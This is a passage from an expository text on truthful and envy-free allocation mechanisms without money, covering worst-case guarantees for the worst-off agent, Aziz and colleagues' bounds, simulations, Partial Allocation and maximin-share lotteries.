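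Giving agent 1 the violin for certain would leave every other agent with 49 points. The optimum is slightly higher, at about 52 points, or roughly half of each agent's total, because agent 1 can give the others small chances at the violin. The rules therefore reach only about a fifth of the optimum. With *n* agents, the same construction limits them to roughly 2/*n* of the optimum.

Aziz and colleagues use this instance to show that the guarantee is of order 1/*n*, and a small change to it removes the remaining factor of two. Each of the nine agents now has 99 goods of her own, each worth just under a point to her, and values the violin at just over a point. She still ranks the violin first, but giving it up loses her only about 1 per cent of her total. The optimum rises to about 99 points, while agent 1 still expects 10. With still more private goods, the ratio approaches 1/10, so the guarantee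 of all three rules is exactly 1/*n*.

This argument uses only the fact that each agent gets 1/*n* of a good that everybody ranks first. Aziz and colleagues call this the favourite share property and point out that it follows from a strong form of envy-freeness, in which nobody would envy anybody under any values consistent with the rankings. If an agent got less than 1/*n* of such a good, somebody else would get more than 1/*n* of it, and she would envy that person if the good made up nearly all of her value. The limit therefore applies to any rule that is envy-free in this sense, even one that uses numerical values.

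### Every rule that uses only rankings

An ordinal mechanism, one that uses only the agents' rankings, need not have the favourite share property. It might, for example, give more of the violin to agents whose other favourites are in demand. Aziz and colleagues show that no such refinement helps. With four agents and five goods, their construction looks like this:

| | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
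|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | violin | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| Agent 2 | violin | *b* | *c* | *d* | *a* |
| Agent 3 | violin | *c* | *d* | *a* | *b* |
| Agent 4 | violin | *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* |

Everybody wants the violin most, and the other goods rotate by one place from each agent to the next. Whatever the mechanism does with these rankings, the four agents' chances of getting the violin add up to at most 1, so at least one agent has a chance of 1/4 or less. Say it is agent 3. Suppose she puts almost all her value on the violin, while each of the others values it at just over half of her total and her second choice at just under half. The rankings are still those in the table, so the allocation is the same and agent 3 gets at most about a quarter of her total. The planner could give her the violin and each of the others her second choice, since the three second choices are different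 goods. Everybody would then get almost half of her total or more.

If the mechanism had favoured agent 3, the same argument would apply to whichever agent it neglected. The rotation makes the agents' situations look alike, so there is no good reason to favour any of them. Aziz and colleagues formalise this by first assigning the agents' names at random, which cannot lower a mechanism's worst-case ratio. Replacing each of the four ordinary goods with a long sequence of nearly equal ones again lowers the limit from about 2/*n* to 1/*n*.

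This proof does not rely on truthfulness. Ordinal rules have the same limit even with honest agents and unlimited computing power, because a ranking does not show that one agent needs the violin and another merely prefers it. Since the three rules attain 1/*n*, no ordinal rule has a better worst-case guarantee than a lottery that ignores the reports. The argument does not apply to mechanisms in which agents report numerical values, though truthfulness limits these mechanisms too.

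### Typical instances

The worst case does not distinguish random serial dictatorship from the probabilistic serial rule, so Aziz and colleagues compared the two in the simulations mentioned earlier. They generated 10,000 instances for every combination of 2 to 9 agents, 2 to 9 goods and eleven levels of agreement between the agents.

The rankings came from a Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of goods it orders differently from a reference ranking. The parameter φ runs from 0 (all rankings identical) to 1 (all rankings equally likely).

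Under Borda utilities, an agent values nine goods at 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 0, so her favourite is worth 22 per cent of her total. Under exponential utilities, each value is half the one before, from 256 down to 1, and her favourite is worth half of the total.

When φ was 0, both rules reached the optimum exactly, because equal shares are optimal when agents are identical. The ratios fell slightly as the rankings became more varied. Under Borda utilities, both rules stayed far above the theoretical limit, and the lowest ratio in a setting was almost the same as the average. Both did worse under exponential utilities, where the probabilistic serial rule did slightly but consistently better than the other. Adding agents lowered the ratios more than adding goods did, which is consistent with the 1/*n* limit.

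Aziz and colleagues also measured how much is lost by requiring envy-freeness alone, using a mechanism that knows the agents' values and picks the best envy-free lottery. In an exhaustive test of 2 to 6 agents with 3 or 4 goods, this mechanism always achieved at least 0.87 of the optimum. The probabilistic serial rule did worse than this mechanism throughout the larger simulations, so most of the rule's loss comes from relying on rankings rather than from ruling out envy.

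The good results are partly due to the choice of utilities. Under Borda utilities with *m* goods, an agent's favourite is worth only 2/*m* of her total. The agents' shares therefore add up to at most 2 under any assignment, and the worst-off agent gets at most 2/*n*. Any rule that guarantees 1/*n*, including the equal lottery, must then reach at least half of the optimum for any number of agents.

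Exponential utilities do not impose such a bound, but like Borda utilities they assign the same value to every agent's first choice, the same value to every agent's second choice, and so on. Agents can therefore differ in which goods they prefer but not in how strongly they prefer them. The instances behind the 1/*n* limit need agents who agree on the best good but differ greatly in how much they value it over the alternatives. The simulations are therefore a fair guide to problems where people's tastes are about equally intense, but are probably too favourable for problems like the inheritance of a violin by one musician and nine collectors. They also assume that agents report their preferences honestly to the probabilistic serial rule.

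### After the draw

All these guarantees concern expected values. In the example with the desk, the lamp and the chair, random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule both leave Fay or Gus with a worthless chair half the time. The equal lottery can turn out even worse if a single draw decides who takes everything.

The draw can be made more even when the number of goods is a multiple of *n*. Divide each agent's ranking into groups of *n* goods, with her *n* favourites in the first group. Since she receives each good with probability 1/*n*, her expected number of goods from each group is exactly one. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, some lottery with these probabilities gives each agent exactly one good from each of her groups in every draw. The draw now depends on the reports, so the mechanism is truthful only in expectation.

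Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, show that the equal lottery can be drawn so that, in every draw, each agent gets at least 1/*n* of her maximin share and would reach her proportional share with one additional good. But an agent who wants fewer than *n* goods may get none of them. By the previous proof about lotteries, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee a positive fraction of OPT in every draw.

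For chores, such a guarantee is possible under a restriction on the costs. Sun and Chen assume that each chore has one publicly known cost, and that each agent either bears that cost or does not mind the chore at all. This is the counterpart of the Santa Claus problem's restricted valuations. Their mechanism, RandChore, works as follows:

1. Each agent reports which chores she does not mind.
2. If anybody does not mind a chore, it goes to one of those agents, chosen at random.
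3. The agents take the remaining chores in turn, from the least costly to the most costly, in a random order that stays the same in every round.

An agent can lie only about whether she minds a chore, since the cost is public. If she claims not to mind a chore that she does mind, she becomes at least as likely to get it. If she claims to mind a chore that she doesn't, she gains nothing by avoiding it. Sun and Chen prove that even a group of agents cannot gain in expected value by lying together.

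Before the draw, the mechanism minimises the largest expected burden on any agent. The chores from step 2 burden nobody. Each chore from step 3 burdens every agent equally, so the total burden is the same however these chores are divided. An equal division is therefore best, and a random order achieves it in expectation.

After the draw, the heaviest burden is at most 2 − 1/*n* times the lowest possible, which is the optimum. The agents take chores in turn, in order of cost, so any two burdens differ by at most the cost *c* of the most expensive chore, and the heaviest burden exceeds the average by at most *c*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The optimum is at least the average, and at least *c* because somebody has to do the most expensive chore. With two agents and chores costing 1, 1 and 2, one agent ends up with a burden of 3 and the other with 1, although an even split of 2 each was possible. The ratio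 of 3/2 in this example equals the bound for two agents, and Sun and Chen show that the mechanism cannot guarantee less than 2 − 1/*n* for any *n*.

The same design does not work for goods. The obvious counterpart gives each good to a random agent among those who want it, and it is also truthful in expectation. But if ten agents want a violin worth 1, and nine of them each also want a different good worth 1, the tenth agent's expected value is 1/10 although OPT is 1. Giving a chore to an agent who does not mind it relieves everyone else, but finding an agent who does not want the violin does not help the ten who do.

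Sun and Chen's other mechanism, RandMixed, covers two agents and items that may be goods for one and chores for the other. It assumes that each item has a publicly known gain and cost, and that each agent gets either the gain, the cost or nothing from it. The mechanism gives each item on which the agents differ to the one who values it more, and divides the rest between them at random. It is truthful in expectation and always maximises the sum of values, but it guarantees nothing to the worst-off agent after the draw. If agent 1 wants three goods worth 1 each and agent 2 wants only one of them, agent 1 gets the two uncontested goods and the agents draw lots for the third. Agent 2's expected value is 1/2, and half of the time agent 2 gets nothing, although OPT is 1.

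## A limit on every truthful randomised mechanism

Ordinal mechanisms cannot guarantee more than 1/*n* of the optimum because a ranking does not distinguish an agent who needs the violin from one who merely prefers it. Numerical values would, if agents reported them honestly. Nobody knows whether a truthful mechanism that asks for numbers can beat 1/*n*, but Aziz and colleagues proved that it cannot come close to guaranteeing a constant fraction of the optimum.

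### Honest numbers without money

It is possible to get honest numbers without payments. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, use a lottery from earlier work that offers one agent a choice among three goods. She values her favourite at 1 and her least favourite at 0, and she reports a number *r* between 0 and 1 for the good in the middle. The lottery then gives her

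- her favourite with probability (6 − 2*r*³)/8,
- the middle good with probability (1 + 3*r*²)/8,
- her least favourite with probability (1 − 3*r*² + 2*r*³)/8.

If her true value for the middle good is *a*, her expected value is (6 − 2*r*³ + *a*(1 + 3*r*²))/8. Its slope in *r* is 6*r*(*a* − *r*)/8, which is positive below *a* and negative above it, so she does best by reporting *a* exactly. A higher report gives her more of the middle good but a smaller chance at the favourite, and this loss deters her from overstating, as a payment would.

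Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use this lottery in a mechanism for three agents and three goods. The mechanism orders the agents at random, gives the first the lottery, lets the second choose between the two remaining goods, and gives the third the last good. It achieves at least 0.699 of the highest possible total value, while no ordinal mechanism can guarantee more than 2/3. The gain is small and concerns the sum of values, but it shows that numerical reports can help even when agents are strategic.

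Aziz and colleagues proved that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation guarantees the worst-off agent more than a fraction of order *n*^(−1/5) of the best egalitarian value that any lottery can achieve. The theorem covers mechanisms that use numerical reports in any way, including those that sometimes leave goods unallocated. Because additive agents value a lottery and the corresponding fractional allocation equally, the theorem also applies to truthful rules for dividing land or computing time.

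### Villagers, gardeners and anglers

The proof needs many agents, and a story makes its instance easier to follow. Suppose that 256 villages share one lake house, and each village also has one allotment garden. Everyone has 12 points to divide among the goods:

| | Number of agents | Lake house | Allotment in own village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglers | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Villagers | 256, one per village | 11 | 1 |
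| Gardeners | 1,024, four per village | 0 | 12 |

Nobody values an allotment in another village. There are 1,296 agents in all.

A planner who knew the values would divide the lake house equally among the anglers, giving each a 1/16 chance of it. In each village, the planner would give the allotment to the villager with probability 3/4 and to each gardener with probability 1/16. Each of these agents would then expect 0.75 points. No lottery gives the worst-off agent more, so the optimal egalitarian value is 0.75/12, or 1/16.

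Take any mechanism that is truthful in expectation. As with ordinal mechanisms, we can randomly shuffle the agents' names first without lowering the worst-case ratio. The mechanism stays truthful because reporting honestly is best for each agent under every shuffle. We can therefore assume that agents who submit the same report get the same chances.

Suppose one of the villagers, Vera, wanted only the allotment. Her report would then match those of the four gardeners in her village, so an anonymous mechanism could give each of the five at most a 1/5 chance of getting it. In fact, Vera mostly wants the lake house. If reporting that gave her a better than 1/5 chance of the allotment, she would gain by making the same report when she wanted only the allotment. A truthful mechanism therefore gives the real Vera the allotment with probability at most 1/5, far below the 3/4 she needs, and her value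 from it is at most 0.2 points. The same argument applies to each villager separately.

The lake house cannot make up the difference for all of them. The 256 villagers' chances of getting it add up to at most 1, so at least one villager has a chance of 1/256 or less, worth at most 11/256 points, or 0.043. That villager's total is at most 0.243 points, less than a third of the optimal 0.75.

For the general case, let there be *s* anglers and *s*² villages with √*s* gardeners each, and let each villager put a fraction 1/(*s* − √*s*) of her value on the allotment. The optimum is then 1/*s*. Some villager gets at most about *s*^(−3/2) from her allotment and *s*^(−2) from the lake house, so the ratio is of order 1/√*s*. Most of the *n* agents are the *s*^(5/2) gardeners, so the ratio is of order *n*^(−1/5).

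The conflict comes from how the egalitarian optimum treats weak preferences. Vera gets twelve times a gardener's share of the allotment because she cares so little about it and would otherwise have almost nothing. Agents who want the allotment badly therefore have a reason to claim that they hardly want it. The anglers play no part in this and are included mainly to keep the optimal allocation simple.

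### Better group sizes

The same proof gives a stronger limit if the groups have different sizes. Suppose there are *b* villages, each with *r* gardeners and no anglers, and each villager puts a fraction ε of her value on her allotment and the rest on the lake house.

Even without using the lake house, a planner can give everybody a share of 1/(*r* + 1/ε), by giving each villager 1/ε times as much of the allotment as each gardener. Under a truthful mechanism, some villager gets less than ε/*r* from the allotment and 1/*b* from the lake house together. The ratio is therefore less than

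(ε/*r* + 1/*b*)(*r* + 1/ε) = ε + 1/*r* + *r*/*b* + 1/(ε*b*).

If we set ε = 1/*k*, *r* = *k* and *b* = *k*², each of the four terms is 1/*k* and the limit is 4/*k*. There are *n* = *k*² + *k*³ agents, so the limit is of order *n*^(−1/3), which is stronger than the published *n*^(−1/5). In the published instance, the term 1/*r* is much larger than the others because there are too few gardeners in each village.

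Other values of *r* and *b* would not make this bound fall faster. The product (1/*r*)² · (*r*/*b*) is 1/(*rb*), which is at least 1/*n* because the instance contains *rb* gardeners. The larger of 1/*r* and *r*/*b* is therefore at least *n*^(−1/3). Proving a limit closer to 1/*n* needs a different kind of instance or another way of using truthfulness.

When *k* = 100, there are 10,000 villages with 100 gardeners each, and each villager gives 99 of her 100 points to the lake house and one to her allotment. If the villagers share the lake house equally, the optimum is 0.505 points for everybody. Each villager gets 0.495 points from a chance of about 0.495 at her allotment, and 0.0099 points from a chance of 1/10,000 at the lake house. Under a truthful mechanism, her chance at the allotment is at most 1/101, which is worth 0.0099 points, and some villager's chance at the lake house is at most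 1/10,000. That villager gets at most 0.0198 points, or 3.9 per cent of the optimum. The published sizes give a limit of 6.7 per cent for a similar number of agents.

| *k* | Number of agents | Most a truthful mechanism can guarantee | What the equal lottery guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.77 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.33 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 1,010,000 | 0.039 | 0.000001 |

The limit is weak for small groups. With 36 heirs, it does not rule out a truthful mechanism that guarantees three quarters of the optimum. At around a thousand agents, the published sizes do about as well as the new ones, which are better only for larger groups.

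Random serial dictatorship almost attains the limit in this instance. With *k* = 100, a villager has a 1/10,000 chance of being the first villager to choose, in which case she takes the lake house. Otherwise she gets the allotment if she chooses before all the gardeners in her village. This gives her 0.0197 points on average, assuming that no gardener who misses out on the allotment takes the lake house out of indifference. Random serial dictatorship already achieves order *n*^(−1/3) on the village instances, so they cannot be used to prove that truthful mechanisms do worse than that.

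### Envy-free mechanisms face the same limit

The argument is shorter if the mechanism must be envy-free in expectation, whether or not it is truthful. A gardener wants only the allotment, so she envies the villager if the villager has a better chance of getting it. Envy-freeness therefore limits the villager's chance to at most an equal share among everybody in the village who wants the allotment. The rest of the calculation is the same. Aziz and colleagues derive their limit of order *n*^(−1/5) for envy-free mechanisms from the instance with anglers, and the better group sizes again strengthen it to *n*^(−1/3).

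Envy-free mechanisms include two well-known markets with artificial money. In competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, every agent receives the same budget of tokens, which are worthless outside the market, and the mechanism finds prices at which the agents' preferred purchases exactly use up the goods. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a version in 1979, the pseudo-market, for assigning one good to each agent. In it, *n* agents buy probabilities of receiving *n* goods, and each agent's probabilities must add up to 1. *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) explains that nobody is envious because, with equal budgets, each agent could have bought anybody else's lottery. According to *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (2024), an equilibrium always exists and is Pareto efficient.

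These markets make full use of numerical values, but they do poorly in the villages because equal budgets give nothing extra to somebody who gets little value from each token. With *k* = 100 and a budget of one token each, an allotment costs about 100 tokens and the lake house about 9,900. A villager's token buys her lottery tickets worth 0.01 points, which is 2 per cent of the optimum and about half of what random serial dictatorship gives her. Adding enough worthless goods to give everyone exactly one good makes no difference, since the pseudo-market still has an equilibrium with the same prices.

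The guarantee of competitive equilibrium from equal incomes is of order 1/*n*, and a simpler instance gives the upper bound. A collector values 99 paintings equally, and each of 99 other people wants just one of them, a different one each. All the paintings have the same price, so the collector buys 1/100 of each, and the others get 99/100 of the painting they want. The collector gets 1/100 of her total value, but splitting every painting equally between her and the person who wants it would give everybody half of their total value. The ratio is 1/50, or 2/*n* with *n* agents. The equilibrium is envy-free and therefore proportional, so its guarantee is also at least 1/*n*.

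The paintings example does not limit envy-free mechanisms in general, because the half-and-half division is also envy-free, and a mechanism that searches for the best envy-free lottery would find it. That mechanism's worst case lies between 1/*n* and order *n*^(−1/3), a much wider range than for whole goods, where Celine and colleagues determined the price of EF1 to within a factor of about two. In the simulations with exponential utilities, the mechanism's loss rose slightly at first as the agents' rankings became more varied, but with larger numbers of agents it then fell again, because people increasingly wanted different goods.

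Envy-freeness and truthfulness are separate requirements, though they lead to the same limit here. Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019) note in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* that the pseudo-market gives agents strong incentives to misreport, especially when there are few agents. They also recall Lin Zhou's 1990 theorem that no truthful mechanism treating agents alike always produces a lottery that is Pareto efficient in expectation.

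### Is 1/n the true order?

Aziz and colleagues conjecture that no truthful mechanism guarantees more than order 1/*n*. If so, a lottery that ignores the reports would be as good as any truthful mechanism in the worst case, up to a constant factor. They left the best possible guarantee as an open problem in 2015, and no published work seems to have improved either end of the range since. The known guarantee is 1/*n*, and the limit is order *n*^(−1/5) as published, or *n*^(−1/3) with the better group sizes. For a million agents, the best truthful mechanism might guarantee anywhere from a millionth of the optimum to almost 4 per cent of it.

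They base the conjecture on an analogy with the sum of values, for which the corresponding question has been answered. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study *n* agents who receive one good each. They normalise the values, setting either every agent's total to 1 or her highest value to 1 and her lowest to 0, because without normalisation no truthful mechanism has a useful guarantee. Random serial dictatorship then achieves a fraction of order *n*^(−1/2) of the highest possible sum. No ordinal mechanism, and no mechanism that is truthful in expectation, improves on this by more than a constant factor.

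To see why random serial dictatorship does this well, suppose that values are close to either 0 or 1, which is the worst case for ordinal mechanisms. The best assignment then satisfies some number *k* of agents. If *k* is below √*n*, it is enough that the first agent to choose gets her favourite, worth 1. If *k* is larger, each turn removes at most two of those *k* agents from the ones who can still be satisfied, namely the agent who chooses and the agent whose good she takes. After *t* turns, about *k* − 2*t* of them therefore remain, and the next agent to choose is one of them with probability at least (*k* − 2*t*)/*n*. Summing over the first *k*/2 turns gives about *k*²/4*n*, which is *k*/4*n* of the best sum and so at least 1/(4√*n*) of it.

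The proof of the limit for truthful mechanisms again uses anonymity and a single misreport. In an example with 10,000 agents, 100 are specialists, who each value a different good at 1 and one another's goods at between 0.01 and 0.02. Everybody else values the first specialist's good at 1 and the other 99 at the same low values. The remaining goods are worth almost nothing, so the highest possible sum of values is about 100.

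Suppose one specialist other than the first had the same values as the ordinary agents instead. An anonymous mechanism would have to treat her like more than 9,900 others, so her expected value would be at most about 0.0004. Truthfulness requires that she gain nothing by posing as a specialist in a good worth at least 0.01 to her, so the mechanism can give a real specialist her own good with probability at most about 0.04. The sum is then at most about 8 out of 100.

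A planner who maximises the sum gives goods to the people who want them most, so agents are tempted to exaggerate their wishes, not play them down as in the villages.

*Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015) shows that the sum of values suffers a loss of the same order when agents may lie and play an equilibrium, under both random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule. Aziz and colleagues suggest also studying how the worst-off agent fares in equilibrium. These are all worst-case losses. When values are drawn at random, a truthful mechanism by Halpern achieves about 74.5 per cent of the highest sum in expectation.

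The analogy supports the conjecture only weakly. For the sum of values, truthful mechanisms and ordinal mechanisms have limits of the same order. For the worst-off agent, the 1/*n* limit on ordinal mechanisms comes from instances like the one with the violin, and those instances do not impose the same limit on truthful mechanisms that use numbers. Suppose a mechanism gave the violin to the agent who wants nothing else, and gave each of the other nine the private good she values at 49. If one of the nine claimed to want only the violin, an anonymous mechanism would have two identical reports and could give her at most half of the violin. That is worth 25.5 points to her, less than the 49 she gets by telling the truth.

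Abebe and colleagues turned this possibility into a mechanism for assigning one good to each agent. Their benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, the lottery that maximises the product of the agents' gains over a uniformly random assignment. On an instance almost identical to the one with the violin, random serial dictatorship gives one agent only 1/*n* of what she gets in that solution. They prove that every ordinal mechanism has a loss that grows in proportion to *n*. Their truthful mechanism, which uses numerical reports, gives every agent at least her value in the solution divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

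This does not refute the conjecture, because the Nash bargaining solution can be far from the egalitarian optimum. In the villages with *k* = 100, it gives a villager roughly 2 per cent of the optimum, about as little as equal budgets do. It does mean, though, that a proof of the conjecture would need instances unlike the one with the violin, namely instances where a truthful mechanism cannot identify the agent in need even from numerical reports.

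## Truthful mechanisms built for other fairness targets

Abebe and colleagues' truthful mechanism asks agents for numerical values and guarantees each agent a fraction of what she would get in the Nash bargaining solution. Other truthful mechanisms without payments also set a separate target for each agent and guarantee that nobody falls far below her own. Some guarantee a fraction that does not shrink as the number of agents grows, where the target is either the agent's value in a proportionally fair division or her maximin share. Even if every agent gets a constant fraction of either target, egalitarian welfare can still be a tiny fraction of the best possible.

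### Withholding goods instead of charging for them

A division of splittable goods is proportionally fair if switching to any other division would give the agents percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less. For additive agents, this division maximises the product of their values and is also the market outcome when everyone has the same token budget. In the example where agent 1 values goods *a* and *b* at 60 and 40 and agent 2 values them at 90 and 10, agent 1 gets all of *b* and a sixth of *a*, worth 50. Agent 2 gets the rest of *a*, worth 75.

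Agents can profit by lying to a planner who uses this rule. If agent 1 claims values of 80 and 20, she gets *b* and three eighths of *a*, which is really worth 62.5 to her. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, remove the temptation by throwing some of the goods away. Their Partial Allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. Compute the proportionally fair division from the reports.
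2. For each agent, compute the proportionally fair division among the others as if she were absent.
3. Let her keep only a fraction of her bundle from step 1, and discard the rest. The fraction is the product of the others' values in step 1 divided by the product of their values in step 2.

The fraction is at most 1 because this product cannot be lower for the others when they have all the goods to themselves. In the example, agent 2 has 75 but would have 100 if agent 1 were absent, so agent 1 keeps 75/100 of her bundle. Agent 1 has 50 but would have 100 without agent 2, so agent 2 keeps half.

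| | Proportionally fair value | Fraction kept | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Agent 2 | 75 | 0.5 | 37.5 |

When two agents have equal totals, their final values are always equal, since each is the product of the two fair values divided by the common total.

An agent does best by reporting truthfully. Her final value is her true value for her step 1 bundle, multiplied by the product of the others' reported values in step 1 and divided by a number that her report cannot change. Step 1 chooses the division that maximises this same product, but with her reported value in place of her true one, so a truthful report makes the mechanism maximise her final value. If agent 1 tells the lie above, her bundle is worth 62.5, but agent 2's fair value drops to 56.25. Agent 1 then keeps only 56.25 per cent of her bundle, worth about 35.2, which is less than she would get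 by telling the truth.

The discarded goods work like a fee that nobody collects. If the goods cannot be divided, the mechanism treats the fractions as probabilities and is truthful in expectation.

### Why everyone keeps more than a third

Suppose that Ann leaves and the others divide everything in the proportionally fair way. Compared with the division that included her, Ann loses 100 per cent of her value. The percentage changes cannot add up to more than zero, so the others' gains add up to at most 100 per cent. The product of their growth factors is therefore at most (1 + 1/(*n* − 1))^(*n*−1), which it reaches when each of the *n* − 1 others gains 100/(*n* − 1) per cent. This bound is always below e, about 2.718. The fraction Ann keeps is one over the product, so she gets more than 1/e, or 36.8 per cent, of her proportionally fair value.

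The bound is 1/2 for two agents, 4/9 for three, and 0.387 for ten. It holds with equality when there is a single good that everybody wants, because one agent's departure then raises everybody else's share by the same percentage.

Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee every agent more than (*n* + 1)/2*n* of her proportionally fair value, which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as *n* grows. A version of their two-agent instance has a violin, a cello and 200 books. Suppose a truthful mechanism guarantees a fraction ρ. If agent 1 values every item at 1, and agent 2 values the cello at 201 and everything else at 1, the proportionally fair division gives agent 2 the cello and agent 1 the rest. The mechanism must therefore give agent 1 about ρ of the violin and the books. Shuffling the names of the goods beforehand gives her about the same fraction of each.

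Suppose agent 1 is a violinist who values the violin at 201 and everything else at 1. If she pretended to value all the items equally, she would get about 201ρ from the violin and 200ρ from the books. A truthful mechanism must give her at least that total, about 401ρ, when she is honest. By symmetry, it must do the same for agent 2, the cellist. But the two agents' values add up to at most 201 + 201 + 200 = 602 under any division, so one of them gets at most 301. This limits ρ to about 301/401, or three quarters.

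For large groups, the best possible fraction therefore lies between 0.368 and 0.5. Much better guarantees are possible when every good is in high demand. A second truthful mechanism from Cole and colleagues guarantees each agent a fraction of her fair value equal to the smallest *p*/⌈*p*⌉ over all goods, where *p* is the good's price when each agent has one token. If every good has a price of at least 50 tokens, each agent gets at least 50/51 of her fair value. They have in mind cases such as the Czech voucher privatisation of the early 1990s, when citizens bid for shares in 1,491 state firms.

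### What Partial Allocation does for the worst-off agent

In the equal-budget market, each agent can afford 1/*n* of every good, so a proportionally fair division gives her at least 1/*n* of her total value. After the withholding, she has at least 1/(e*n*) of that total. No agent can get more than her total value, so the mechanism guarantees at least 1/(e*n*) of the optimal egalitarian value.

This is worse than the 1/*n* that an equal lottery guarantees without asking agents for their valuations. In the two-agent example, the equal split gives each agent 50 and Partial Allocation gives each 37.5, while the fractional optimum is 60. The collector who competes with 99 other people for 99 paintings would get a hundredth of her total value under equal budgets. Partial Allocation leaves her 37 per cent of that, or 0.37 per cent of her total value, when the optimum is half. With *n* agents, this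 instance limits the mechanism to about 2/(e*n*) of the optimum, so its guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

The mechanism does far better in the violin instance, where agent 1 wants only the violin and each of the nine others has a private good that she likes almost as much. The proportionally fair division gives agent 1 about 96 per cent of the violin, and she keeps 39 per cent of that, worth 37.4 points. An equal lottery gives her 10 points, and the optimum is about 52. The other nine lose less than half a per cent of their bundles, because nobody would gain much if one of them left.

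Partial Allocation therefore tends to do well when agents can be satisfied with different goods and badly when they compete for the same ones. The equal lottery has the opposite pattern, and with two agents, a coin toss between the two mechanisms has a better guarantee than either. Let *q* be the optimal egalitarian value. The proportionally fair division maximises the product of the two agents' shares, so the product is at least *q*². Partial Allocation gives each agent exactly this product and the equal lottery gives each agent 1/2, so with the coin toss each agent expects at least *q*²/2 + 1/4. This is always at least 1/√2, or about 0.707, of *q*. Both mechanisms are truthful in expectation, so the coin toss is too. In the example it gives each agent 43.75, or 73 per cent of the optimum.

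For *n* agents, the same argument shows that Partial Allocation gives everyone a share of at least *q*ⁿ, which is very small unless *q* is close to 1. Running Partial Allocation with probability 1/*n*² and the equal lottery otherwise raises the guarantee above 1/*n*, but only by slightly less than 1/*n*². For ten agents, it rises from 0.1 to 0.109. A truthful mechanism that uses agents' numerical values can therefore beat 1/*n*, and the conjecture of Aziz and colleagues concerns whether one can beat it by more than a constant factor.

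A similar combination helps with the sum of values. *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) observes that the two-agent version of Partial Allocation does badly when both agents value all the goods equally, because each keeps only half of her share. Cole and colleagues report that combining it with a rule in which one agent dictates the division guarantees two thirds of the highest possible sum when agents' total values are normalised. Dictatorial rules alone cannot guarantee more than half.

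*Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) calls Partial Allocation the state of the art in balancing truthfulness against the product of the agents' values, and looks for a better balance. For the worst-off agent, the main drawback of Partial Allocation is that it wastes goods. In the two-agent example it discards 1/4 of good *b* and 11/24 of good *a*, and returning them would give the agents a reason to lie.

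### Maximin shares without a lottery

When goods are indivisible, it can be impossible to give every agent her proportionally fair value, as when two heirs want one piano. The maximin share is a less demanding target.

*On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2016) studies a mechanism for two agents and *m* goods that gives agent 1 her favourite good and agent 2 everything else. Agent 2 always gets her maximin share, because the missing good comes from only one of the two bundles in her maximin split and she gets all of the other. Agent 1 gets at least 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ of her maximin share, because in any split one bundle has at most ⌊*m*/2⌋ goods, each worth no more than her favourite. With 20 equally valuable goods, she gets one, although her maximin share is worth ten.

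This poor guarantee is the best possible for a deterministic truthful mechanism that hands out all the goods. Amanatidis and colleagues derived the limit from their later description of all such mechanisms as combinations of picking and swapping. Suppose that agent 1 always gets both *a* and *b* when she values them far above everything else. If agent 2 values them just as highly, she gets only goods worth little to her, although her maximin share is at least her value for one of the two. A mechanism with any positive guarantee must therefore let agents choose only one good at a time. Apart from ties, the remaining mechanisms use only the agents' rankings, so asking agents for numerical values cannot improve the guarantee.

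The failure depends on agents being able to lie about their rankings. If the planner knows the rankings and only the exact values are private, the two agents can take turns picking goods in the order 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and so on. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis show that this guarantees each agent two thirds of their maximin share, and that with six or more goods no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more than four fifths.

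### Lotteries that protect every draw

Bu and Tao's equal lottery guarantees each agent 1/*n* of their maximin share in every draw, and an example with ten agents shows why equal chances cannot guarantee more. Ann values each of nine paintings at 10 and each of ten chairs at 1, and the other nine agents want only chairs. Ann's maximin share is 10, because she could put each painting in its own bundle and all the chairs in a tenth. Under the equal lottery she expects 0.9 paintings, so in some draws she gets none. In those draws, each of the other agents needs a chair to get anything they value, so at most one chair is left for Ann, which is worth a tenth of her maximin share.

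Ann should have a better chance at the paintings, which nobody else wants. Babaioff and colleagues achieve this by seating the agents in a circle and defining *n* picking orders, one starting from each seat. In each order, every agent picks one good, and the last agent also takes all the goods left over. Choosing one of these orders at random is truthful, but each order leaves all but one agent with a single good. Babaioff and colleagues therefore construct a different lottery that gives each agent each good with the same probability as before, so it is also truthful in expectation.

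In the new lottery, the agents keep the goods they picked but share the leftovers. The agent who picks in position *i* has lost at most *i* − 1 goods to earlier agents, so at least *n* − *i* + 1 of the bundles that define her maximin share are intact. Her pick together with a fraction 1/(*n* − *i* + 1) of each leftover good would be worth at least her maximin share. But the agents' fractions of each good add up to H*ₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, and only one unit of the good is available, so each fraction must be divided by H*ₙ*. Matching the original probabilities and turning fractions into whole goods lower the guarantee to 1/(H*ₙ*₋₁ + 2), which is about 0.21 for ten agents and 0.11 for a thousand.

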